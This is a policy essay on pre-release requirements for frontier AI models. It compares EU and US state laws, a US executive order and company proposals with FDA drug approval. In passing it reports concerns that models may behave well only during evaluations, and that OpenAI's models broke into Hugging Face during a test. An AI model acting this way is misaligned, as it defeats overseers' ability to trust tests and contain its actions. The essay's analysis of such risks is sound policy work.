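Hospital owners have to install updates and replace machines whose manufacturers have gone out of business. AI developers cannot make them do this, and many owners will need public money and technical help. Only governments can set priorities across sectors, require DNA manufacturers to screen orders, or pay for vaccines and protective equipment that may never be used. Much of this work takes years, so governments need to start before a developer announces a release date.

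## What do laws and current proposals require before a frontier model is released?

The frontier AI laws that governments have passed deal mostly with developers, although governments can also reduce risks themselves, for example by paying for vaccines and helping hospitals install updates. The laws in the European Union and the American states all require large developers to write down how they assess and reduce the most serious risks, but none requires a regulator's approval before a model's release. Only the EU also requires developers to put mitigations in place and lets a regulator intervene if they are inadequate.

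A duty to publish and follow a plan is much weaker than a duty to have mitigations that work. Suppose a company commits in its plan to attack its own filters 100 times before each release and publish a summary of the results. If the filters fail 60 times and the company releases the model anyway, it has still followed its plan.

### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state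 law. The EU rules extend to large-scale manipulation and breaches of fundamental rights, while the state laws concentrate on disasters with dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough, but the voluntary code of practice fills part of that gap. A company that signs the code decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and may release the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Its safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The company also gives the EU's AI Office a report on the risks, the mitigations and its reasons for releasing the model. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

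The developer still decides whether to release the model, and the AI Office does not have to approve the report first. A company that sets a high level of acceptable risk will also find it easier to pass its own test. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand better mitigations, restrict a model, or order the company to withdraw it from the EU market. A developer can therefore follow its plan fully and still break the law if the plan is inadequate. For an open-weight model, a withdrawal order would not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

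### California, New York and Illinois

Of the three American state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, but its main duties start a year later.

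| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must exist before release | Risk assessment and mitigations; under the code, a report for the AI Office | A published safety framework, and a report on the model by the day of release | The same as in California | The same as in California, with the framework due from 2028, and a disclosure statement |
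| Who checks | The AI Office; under the code, usually outside evaluators too | The developer; the state can enforce | The developer, overseen by a new office in the Department of Financial Services | An independent auditor, once a year from 2028 |
| Can the government block a release? | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No | Not because of weak safeguards | Only for lack of a disclosure statement |
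| If mitigations fail | The Commission can demand better ones | The developer reports the most severe incidents | The same as in California, but faster | The same as in New York |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The similarity between the California, New York and Illinois laws is deliberate. New York's final text requires the same safety frameworks and reports on new models as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a national standard in practice, since the big developers operate in all three states.

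Laws like the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* require little of the mitigations themselves. The Act requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies mitigations, and reviews whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The law sets no minimum for any of these steps, so its force depends on how specific the company chooses to be. A company that promised to hold back any model whose filters let through more than 1% of harmful requests would break the law by releasing one at 5%, but it would be very hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. This gives lawyers a reason to advise their clients to promise less.

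A developer can also change its plan, and Illinois gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. A developer could therefore relax a threshold, release the model, and disclose this three weeks later. Anthropic published its reasons when it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, but the Illinois rule would have allowed it to wait until after the launch.

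The developer may publish the report on each new model as late as the day of release. The report must summarize the developer's risk assessments, their results and any role outside evaluators played. Customers can use it to decide whether to buy, but anyone who thinks the safeguards are too weak learns about them when the model is already on sale.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and give the auditor access to unredacted documents. The developer pays, but the fee cannot depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. According to CSIS, California and New York both considered requiring an outside check but dropped the idea.

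The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which mostly means whether it has followed its own framework. An audit could expose a company that skipped its promised tests or whose safety officer had no real authority, but it would reveal little about a company that faithfully followed a poor plan. A yearly audit is also slow for an industry in which OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within about five months in 2026. Few firms can currently do the work, because financial auditors lack the technical expertise and AI safety researchers seldom have audit experience, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

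The Illinois law's one hard condition is that, from January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which covers such things as the company's names, addresses and owners. The law could not hold up a release because a safeguard was missing.

The fines are small for the companies subject to the stricter duties, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. A $1 million fine might not outweigh the benefit of releasing a model one day before a competitor, although a public finding that the company had lied about safety could cost it far more.

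California came close to a stricter law with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut it down. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that match what the industry already does have become law. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues defend the modest approach, arguing that companies have much of the technical expertise and that a premature rule could lock in an ineffective policy. That is a reason not to prescribe a particular filter, but lawmakers could still limit how often a company's chosen filter may fail.

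### The federal order and what followed

The federal government, by contrast, imposes almost no formal requirements but has considerable informal power. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners. The order does not require a developer to fix anything the government finds, and it sets no penalty.

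The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the order, predicted that developers would have to take part anyway. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to CSIS, the directive barred people who were not US citizens from accessing the models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that, in effect, it took the models away from the public altogether. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's citizenship.

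OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the limit as a response to government pressure, and warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch. The delay lasted only 12 days, but the government had now twice decided whether the public could use a new model, and had no published standard either time.

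The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a licensing system that Congress never authorised. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could use the same power to favour a friendly company or demand political changes to a model's answers. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure and a right to challenge them in court. It also mentions two early bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

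The administration has since written a framework for the voluntary reviews. On 3 August it announced that it had met the order's deadline, but it did not disclose the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day it showed the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The text was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

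Most public information about Trump's AI framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it. If companies follow them, these rules amount to mitigations for internal use, which few other regimes address so concretely.

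Officials also asked companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible. Testers can then examine the safeguards that customers will encounter. But a developer that learns of a serious flaw this close to release has little time to fix it without postponing the launch.

The framework excludes open models, for which a review before release could matter most because nobody can recall published weights. The administration may have concluded that a voluntary scheme could never bind the foreign companies that release many of the strongest open-weight models, but American developers of open-weight models could still have taken part.

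The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the evaluation standards. A separate standards agency would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, while classified details could stay secret. The government's civilian testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with five developers to test their models before release, but these are voluntary too.

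### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to replace this arrangement with mandatory rules. OpenAI published its blueprint in early June, and Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) eight days later. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, annotates OpenAI's blueprint line by line.

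| | Federal order | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must exist before release | Nothing compulsory | Safeguards, and an evaluation by CAISI unless it misses its deadline | Tests for four risks, a safety framework and, by release, a published account of any significantly more capable model |
| Who checks | The NSA and other officials | CAISI, plus a yearly auditor | An independent evaluator; perhaps later a government agency |
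| Can the government block a release? | Not under the order, though it has used export controls | No | Yes, under the options it offers lawmakers |
| If mitigations fail | No published rule | CAISI recommends changes; the developer publishes its response | Fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
| Penalty | None | "Enforceable consequences", without amounts | Fines that rise with repeated violations and global revenue |

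Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would test the most capable models and their safeguards before the public could use them. The developer would publish the findings and its response, but could release the model even if CAISI advised against it. If CAISI ran out of time for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan points out that the check would be weakest when CAISI had many models to test. If three companies submitted models in the same month, all three models might reach the market untested. CAISI would also have to compete with AI companies for the same experts, on a budget of about $100 million a year, the figure implied by a draft House bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The deadline does protect developers from a slow or hostile agency, and Khan sees value in not giving one government office control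 over every release. Khan's alternative is a time-limited extension when CAISI misses the deadline, which would keep pressure on the agency without letting an untested model through automatically.

OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could do this in a single vote, whereas CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify assessors. In the meantime, developers could be free of state rules before a federal system is working. Anthropic's framework would let Congress override state law only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals, and only for the specific functions the federal law took over.

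Anthropic proposes stronger enforcement than OpenAI does. Its proposed rules would cover biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it, stating any disagreement. The government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient.

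An agency could then act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The last condition concerns whether the mitigations work, which the American state laws leave the company to judge.

But the framework does not clearly require an evaluator to finish a review before each release. Developers would engage an evaluator "regularly", and the published review would focus on the latest risk report, which could be months old when a new model appears. Most of the agency's remedies would also come after a release. The agency could fine the company, forbid its next model, or restrict the current one.

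Anthropic also suggests that perhaps the agency should not act on its own view of the risk. This would limit political interference, but if the developer and a lenient evaluator both approved a dangerous model, the agency could not intervene. In the framework, Anthropic presents these powers as options and accepts that lawmakers might start with something lighter.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and argues that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards. His main example is the Federal Aviation Administration, and he proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so disclosure was the most that lawmakers could usefully require, but he thinks Mythos Preview's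 hacking ability changed that.

By November, Amodei wanted controls well before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for putting evaluators inside the companies and giving government the power to block risky training. It also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A rule that applies only at public release would not cover that use.

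In October, Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval, which would put the burden of proof on developers and bar them from selling a model until a regulator was satisfied. The Future of Life Institute's AI Threat Prevention Act would require independent testing before use. Neither proposal is law.

Any American law that lets officials block a release would also have to survive in court. Judges may treat a model's code or answers as constitutionally protected speech. If they do, a licensing law would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal, and the government would have to justify each refusal. No agency has clear authority to license models today, so Congress would have to grant it. Anthropic suggests that the agency should have to sue before it can impose a remedy, which would address some of these concerns but make the agency slower to act.

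### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that bind them to suit themselves, often to their competitors' disadvantage. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had applied the term to Amodei's November plan. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already employs the safety staff and works with the outside testers that such a law would require, while a newcomer would have to find them. A mandatory wait between models could also help whichever company was ahead when the law took effect.

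Khan finds the same danger in OpenAI's blueprint, because audits and evaluations would impose a cost on a startup just as it reaches the frontier. OpenAI promises to avoid needless barriers for startups, but does not say where the threshold would be or who would pay.

Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company of that size can afford an evaluator, although a long delay might still hurt it more than it would hurt an established rival. The framework would also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and let developers challenge its decisions in court.

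Self-interest cannot explain all the support for stricter rules. Hinton left Google in 2023 and wants a stricter system than Anthropic's framework. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, so a power to block dangerous ones would apply to its own products early. A commercial motive is still possible, but a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, as seat belt makers did.

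Companies can also capture a regulator by keeping its rules weak. State laws that require little beyond existing industry practice suit large developers. A federal framework might suit them too if the government discussed it with selected companies and then withheld it from everyone else, including smaller developers that might one day fall under it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details. A voluntary scheme can therefore favour established companies as easily as a compulsory one, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

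Companies may gain their most lasting influence by helping to design the tests, because whoever designs a test largely decides which models count as dangerous. Scientists have not agreed on how to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work out the methods with developers, using measurements the developers supply. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them, and keep the final say over their content. CAISI would also have to hire people from the companies it tests, so Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods for staff who move between CAISI and those companies.

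## Where does the comparison between drugs and AI models hold, and where does it fail?

People who want governments to be able to block a release, including Hinton and Amodei, often point to drug regulation as proof that this can work. The comparison is strongest on incentives. A company earns nothing from a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong reason to produce the evidence the agency wants. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that companies have the most reason to comply before they enter the market, and that the FDA's power drops sharply afterwards. Consistent with this, Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) cites a count showing that, five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 study commitments attached to them.

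The need for approval can also influence a company long after its first product is on sale. Drug companies make more money from new drugs than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application. This incentive could work even better for AI developers, who release new models every few months and would need approval far more often.

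Requiring approval also makes companies learn more about their products. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, recounts that Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence of safety before sale. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whom AI Now Institute cites, argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that regulators learn from every application about the risks and what evidence to ask for next time.

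These three reports are more cautious than the slogan "an FDA for AI". The Ada Lovelace Institute drew mainly on the FDA's rules for high-risk medical devices and software, and *Certified Safe* takes most of its procedure from aircraft certification. AI Now Institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications of AI better than the general models they are built on, because nobody can list in advance all the harm a general model might do.

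### What drug approval takes for granted

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell argue that approval works only if the regulator can identify the product and its maker, measure the risks, see whether the company has done the tests, and notice anyone who sells without permission. Drugs largely meet these conditions. A company registers a new molecule with the FDA before testing it on people, and hospitals and outside scientists take part in the trials. Selling an unapproved drug widely is hard because insurers won't pay for it. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they can detect it and estimate how often it will happen.

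Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier models meet the same conditions. Anyone who adapts a model or connects it to new tools may change what it can do, so it is unclear when a regulator should treat the result as a new product. Companies that build services on a model can also change its risks, but they often know less about the model than its developer does.

The harms of AI models are also much harder to estimate than those of drugs. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when people can list what might happen but cannot put probabilities on it. With AI, they may not even be able to complete the list. Carpenter and Ezell compare safety testing of models to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and testers of an AI model may likewise miss a danger because nobody has imagined it.

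A badly regulated medicine mostly hurts patients in the country that allows it, whereas criminals can use an AI model released in one country to attack hospitals in another. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicine.

Developers may also train or use models without telling anyone. Companies that supply computing power could probably detect the largest training runs because they use so much of it, but this check weakens as training gets cheaper. Regulators would also need many more staff. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the EU unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI started with 36 people.

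Still, Carpenter and Ezell write that nothing in their analysis "should be construed as an impossibility result". The two main obstacles they see are enforcing the tests and restrictions and, perhaps more important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Both could shrink as regulators gain experience and tests improve. The second has shrunk since 2024 for hacking, though not for loss of control, because testers can count the previously unknown flaws that a model finds and turns into working attacks.

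### A product that keeps changing

A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, so a doctor can apply the trial's results to the next patient. A developer may update a model many times after testing it, and an incident involving one version may reveal little about the next. Requiring a full review of every update would be slow and could delay repairs to the safeguards.

The FDA has had to deal with medical software that changes after approval. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a company can agree with the agency in advance on the kinds of change it may make without new approval, but a new use still needs a new application. An AI regulator could similarly let developers improve a filter freely but require new tests when they make the model more capable. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers repeat a large, representative sample of the earlier tests whenever they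 retrain a model during the approval process.

Medical devices also show how such a system can go wrong. The FDA has a quicker route for devices that resemble one already on the market. Each device can closely resemble the last, but after several generations the newest may have little in common with the one the agency originally examined. The European code of practice risks the same problem by exempting similar models from outside evaluation. A developer could make ten small improvements, none of which seems to justify a new evaluation, and end up with a much more dangerous model. Comparing each version with the last one that outsiders fully tested would prevent this.

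### One use or thousands

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, and agrees with the company before the trial on what result will count as success. But a single frontier model may write advertisements, repair software and answer questions about viruses, and its developer may make few specific claims that a regulator could test.

This is a serious objection to certifying a whole model as safe, but a weaker one to requiring mitigations to ship with new capabilities. The thalidomide and clozapine programmes each targeted a single harm. A regulator could likewise require safeguards against a model helping with biological weapons without assessing the model's unrelated abilities. Such a requirement would still miss any danger nobody had thought to test for.

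The comparison is harder to apply to benefits. The FDA can accept a dangerous cancer drug because a trial has measured how much it helps. The AI Now Institute complains that AI policy concentrates on harm and rarely requires developers to prove that their products do any good. Without such evidence, a regulator cannot judge how much risk is worth accepting. It could measure some benefits, such as how many software flaws defenders fix with a model's help, but it would struggle to quantify the value of a general assistant used by millions of people.

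### No pharmacist, and users who want to do harm

Doctors and pharmacists can keep a drug from a patient, and insurers can decline to pay for one they consider useless. None of them works for the manufacturer. AI Now Institute calls them a second line of defence when the FDA has not been strict enough. By contrast, most people who use an AI model get it directly from the company that profits from their use.

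Account checks and access tiers partly fill the pharmacist's role for AI models. A developer can ask a security researcher for proof of employment before allowing advanced hacking work. But no document proves that an applicant will use a flaw to repair software rather than attack it, so the developer has no equivalent of the negative pregnancy test a pharmacist can check. Checks by independent professionals can also fail, since doctors gave fast-acting fentanyl to thousands of patients who should not have had it.

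A model's failure rate is also harder to interpret than a drug's, because some people deliberately look for ways around the model's safeguards. If a drug injures one patient in 1,000, a regulator can expect about 1,000 injuries among a million similar patients. If a filter lets through one harmful request in 1,000, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once, unless the developer closes the account first. The attacker can then reuse or publish the successful method, and the old failure rate no longer predicts how often the filter will fail. A developer therefore has to keep attacking its own filters after release.

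Opioids are the closest drug comparison to AI models, because some patients, doctors and companies had reasons to defeat the restrictions. Regulators did much worse with opioids than with thalidomide, whose patients mostly shared the programme's goal. An AI regulator should expect results more like those for opioids wherever the danger comes from people who want to cause harm.

A patient who takes a risky drug usually also receives the benefit and can refuse to take it, but the victim of a cyberattack has no such choice. *Certified Safe* notes that users and developers get most of the gains from AI while the wider population bears much of the risk. Many drug safety programmes aim to warn the user, but warning an AI model's user does not protect the victim if that user is the attacker.

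A model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. Carpenter and Ezell cite the concern that training could teach advanced models to behave well only during evaluations. Drug regulators don't have an equivalent problem, because a molecule has the same effect on the liver inside and outside a trial.

### When a recall comes too late

In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find Elixir Sulfanilamide, and they recovered the 234 gallons that remained. This was too late for the people who had already taken it, but it kept anyone else from drinking what was seized. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can act faster and more completely, withdrawing it from everyone within minutes. It can't do this once the weights are public.

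AI models can also do damage before they go on sale. A drug that a company abandons during development usually goes unused, so it poses little danger to the public. But thieves could steal an unreleased model, or its developer could use it internally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that a regulator should step in once it can identify a risk but before the risk spreads. For AI, that may be well before the product goes on sale.

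*Certified Safe* would require developers to get permission twice, before training a model above a certain size and before releasing it. Before training, the developer would have to describe the model, estimate its capabilities and show that its security was good enough. During training, the regulator and developer would agree on the requirements for release. The regulator would then check the results and could repeat some of the tests. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company might still secretly use a model internally, or release a different version from the one the regulator had approved.

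### Years of trials, weeks of tests

Drug trials are slow partly because harm and benefit take time to appear in people. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the first phase typically involves fewer than 100 people and lasts several months, the second involves up to several hundred patients and can take two years, and the third involves up to 3,000 volunteers and takes one to four years. By contrast, the voluntary American scheme for AI gives the government no more than 30 days.

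Testers can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon, so testing a model for less time than a drug is not necessarily careless. But most of these tests measure what the model answers. They do not show what a person could do with the answers, which is what matters if the fear is that a novice will make a weapon.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a clinical trial of that question. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The models included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with its ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse, but the filters that normally block dangerous answers were off for the trial.

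Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody gave them a procedure or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main question was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Too few people in either group succeeded to show that AI was useless. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 76% reduction in the chance of success to an increase of 2.6 times.

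When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected many more successes than they saw, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw, they would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling.

Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses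 more of the data than the main result does, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test with the same result.

The models had done well on written biology tests, and some of the trial's findings may help explain why this did not carry over to the lab. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a photo of their work.

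The trial is good evidence that a model can score highly on a written test without being able to turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. It is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the models were. A real attempt would be harder because it would also involve obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project, none of which the participants had to do. But a trained biologist or an organised group might get far more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

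The trial provides even less evidence about later models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and participants began using it at once, as if a drug company had changed the tablets partway through a study. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the models used were at least six months old. Only another trial could show whether a better model would give correct DNA sequences, removing one of the main obstacles, or leave novices struggling with the same practical skills.

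Developers cannot run an eight-week trial for every update, but they could run one when written tests show a large jump in ability. The results would also show how far to trust the written tests. A score on a biology test is a surrogate measure, like those the FDA accepts for some drugs, and Hong and colleagues give reason to doubt that it predicts success in the laboratory. A further trial could give two groups the same model, with the filters on for only one group, to measure how much protection the filters provide.

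No law required this trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it and had a seat on its advisory board but did not control the study. If approval depended on such evidence, developers would have a strong reason to pay for larger trials and start them earlier.

### Where AI is easier to regulate

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see more of what its users do than any drug company can. Its logs can show whether a filter blocked a request, though not what happened to a victim. For the drug bosentan, researchers had to infer from incomplete insurance claims whether patients had taken their liver tests.

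Developers can also change a safeguard for all their users at once. Changes to the isotretinoin programme took three years and required thousands of pharmacies to learn a new procedure, but a developer that discovers a new attack can respond by retraining a filter. This also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a faulty update immediately weakens the protection for every user.

Comparing two safeguards is easier too, because a developer can attack two versions of a filter before release without putting anyone at risk. If both are good enough for public use, the developer can then assign them to different users at random and see which blocks more harmful requests and fewer legitimate ones. Developers of open-weight models can run only the pre-release tests.

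The number of companies to certify is also manageable for now. *Certified Safe* points out that only the most capable models pose the largest risks and that few firms can afford to train them. Certifying thousands of small developers would be unworkable. The most expensive models already cost over $100 million to train in 2024, so a laboratory trial or an outside evaluation need not add much to their developers' costs. The expense would be a much greater burden for a small company that adapts someone else's model.

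### What AI regulators can learn from the FDA

Despite these differences, the strongest lesson from drug regulation is that a regulator should settle, while a company still needs its permission, what evidence the company must produce. The FDA agrees with a company on the measure of success before a trial begins, which makes it harder for the company to choose a flattering measure afterwards. An AI regulator could do the same for a filter or a laboratory trial, even though it cannot estimate the total risk of a model. It would have to treat any approval as provisional, because attackers learn and the model changes.

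Regulators also need some expertise from outside the companies they oversee. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that about a quarter of the members of FDA advisory committees had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. The problem could be worse in AI, where a few companies hold much of the knowledge. The institute favours funding the regulator through compulsory fees from developers, which would provide a reliable income, but the AI Now Institute warns that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay its fees, which gives them influence over it. A legislature could collect the fees but keep companies out of decisions about how the regulator spends them.

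The FDA gained its powers in stages. The 1906 law let the government act against bad drugs already on sale. Companies had to submit evidence of safety from 1938 and proof that their drugs worked from 1962. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a similar path for AI, starting with light conditions for approval and strong disclosure, then moving to stricter standards as the tests improve. Other countries may follow one that adopts tough rules early. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe once regulated drugs less strictly than the United States and later moved towards the American approach.

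But Congress strengthened the drug laws after people had died, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from. An AI regulator would therefore have to learn as much as it could from smaller failures, such as the Hugging Face breach, which California did not require OpenAI to report.

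## What should a requirement contain, and when is it worth the delay?

Holding a model back until its mitigations work prevents some harm, but the public can't use the model in the meantime. A simple formula shows when the delay is worthwhile. Suppose people would use a new model for T months before a better one replaced it, and each month of use brings a benefit b and an expected harm h. A mitigation that will take another d months to finish would remove a share e of the harm, but it would impose a monthly burden c, such as the work people lose when a filter blocks legitimate requests. The developer can wait for the mitigation, or release the model now and promise to add it later, in which case the mitigation arrives after d months with probability p.

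Waiting gives up d months of unprotected use, each worth b − h. In return, the mitigation is certain to be there for the remaining T − d months, and is worth eh − c in each of them. But the promise might have produced the mitigation anyway, so this gain counts only with probability 1 − p. Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − p)(T − d)(eh − c) > d(b − h)

### An example with imaginary numbers

This example uses T = 12, d = 2, b = 10, h = 4 and c = 0.5, which are invented values in arbitrary units. The two-month delay loses 2 × (10 − 4) = 12 units of net benefit. If the mitigation would never arrive without the wait (p = 0), waiting is worthwhile only if e exceeds 0.425. In that case, waiting two months for a filter that stops a third of the harm would leave the public worse off than releasing the model without a filter.

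Now suppose the mitigation removes 90% of the harm. Waiting is then worth 91 over the year, compared with 72 for releasing the model and never adding the mitigation. Releasing it with a promise that is certain to be kept is worth 103. Waiting is better only if p is below about 0.61. The table shows how the longest worthwhile delay shrinks as the promise becomes more reliable.

| Chance that the promised mitigation arrives | Longest delay worth accepting |
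|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 months |
| 50% | 2.5 months |
| 75% | 1.4 months |
| 90% | 0.6 months |
| 100% | None |

If the promise is certain to be kept (p = 1), the left side of the formula is zero, and waiting is better only when the harm during the gap exceeds the benefit. A regulator that can make companies keep their promises therefore has less need to require delay. The mitigation also has to arrive on time. If it were certain to arrive but took eight months instead of two, releasing the model at once would be worth about 84, less than the 91 from waiting. Drug companies eventually finish most of the studies they are obliged to do, but often years after doctors needed the results.

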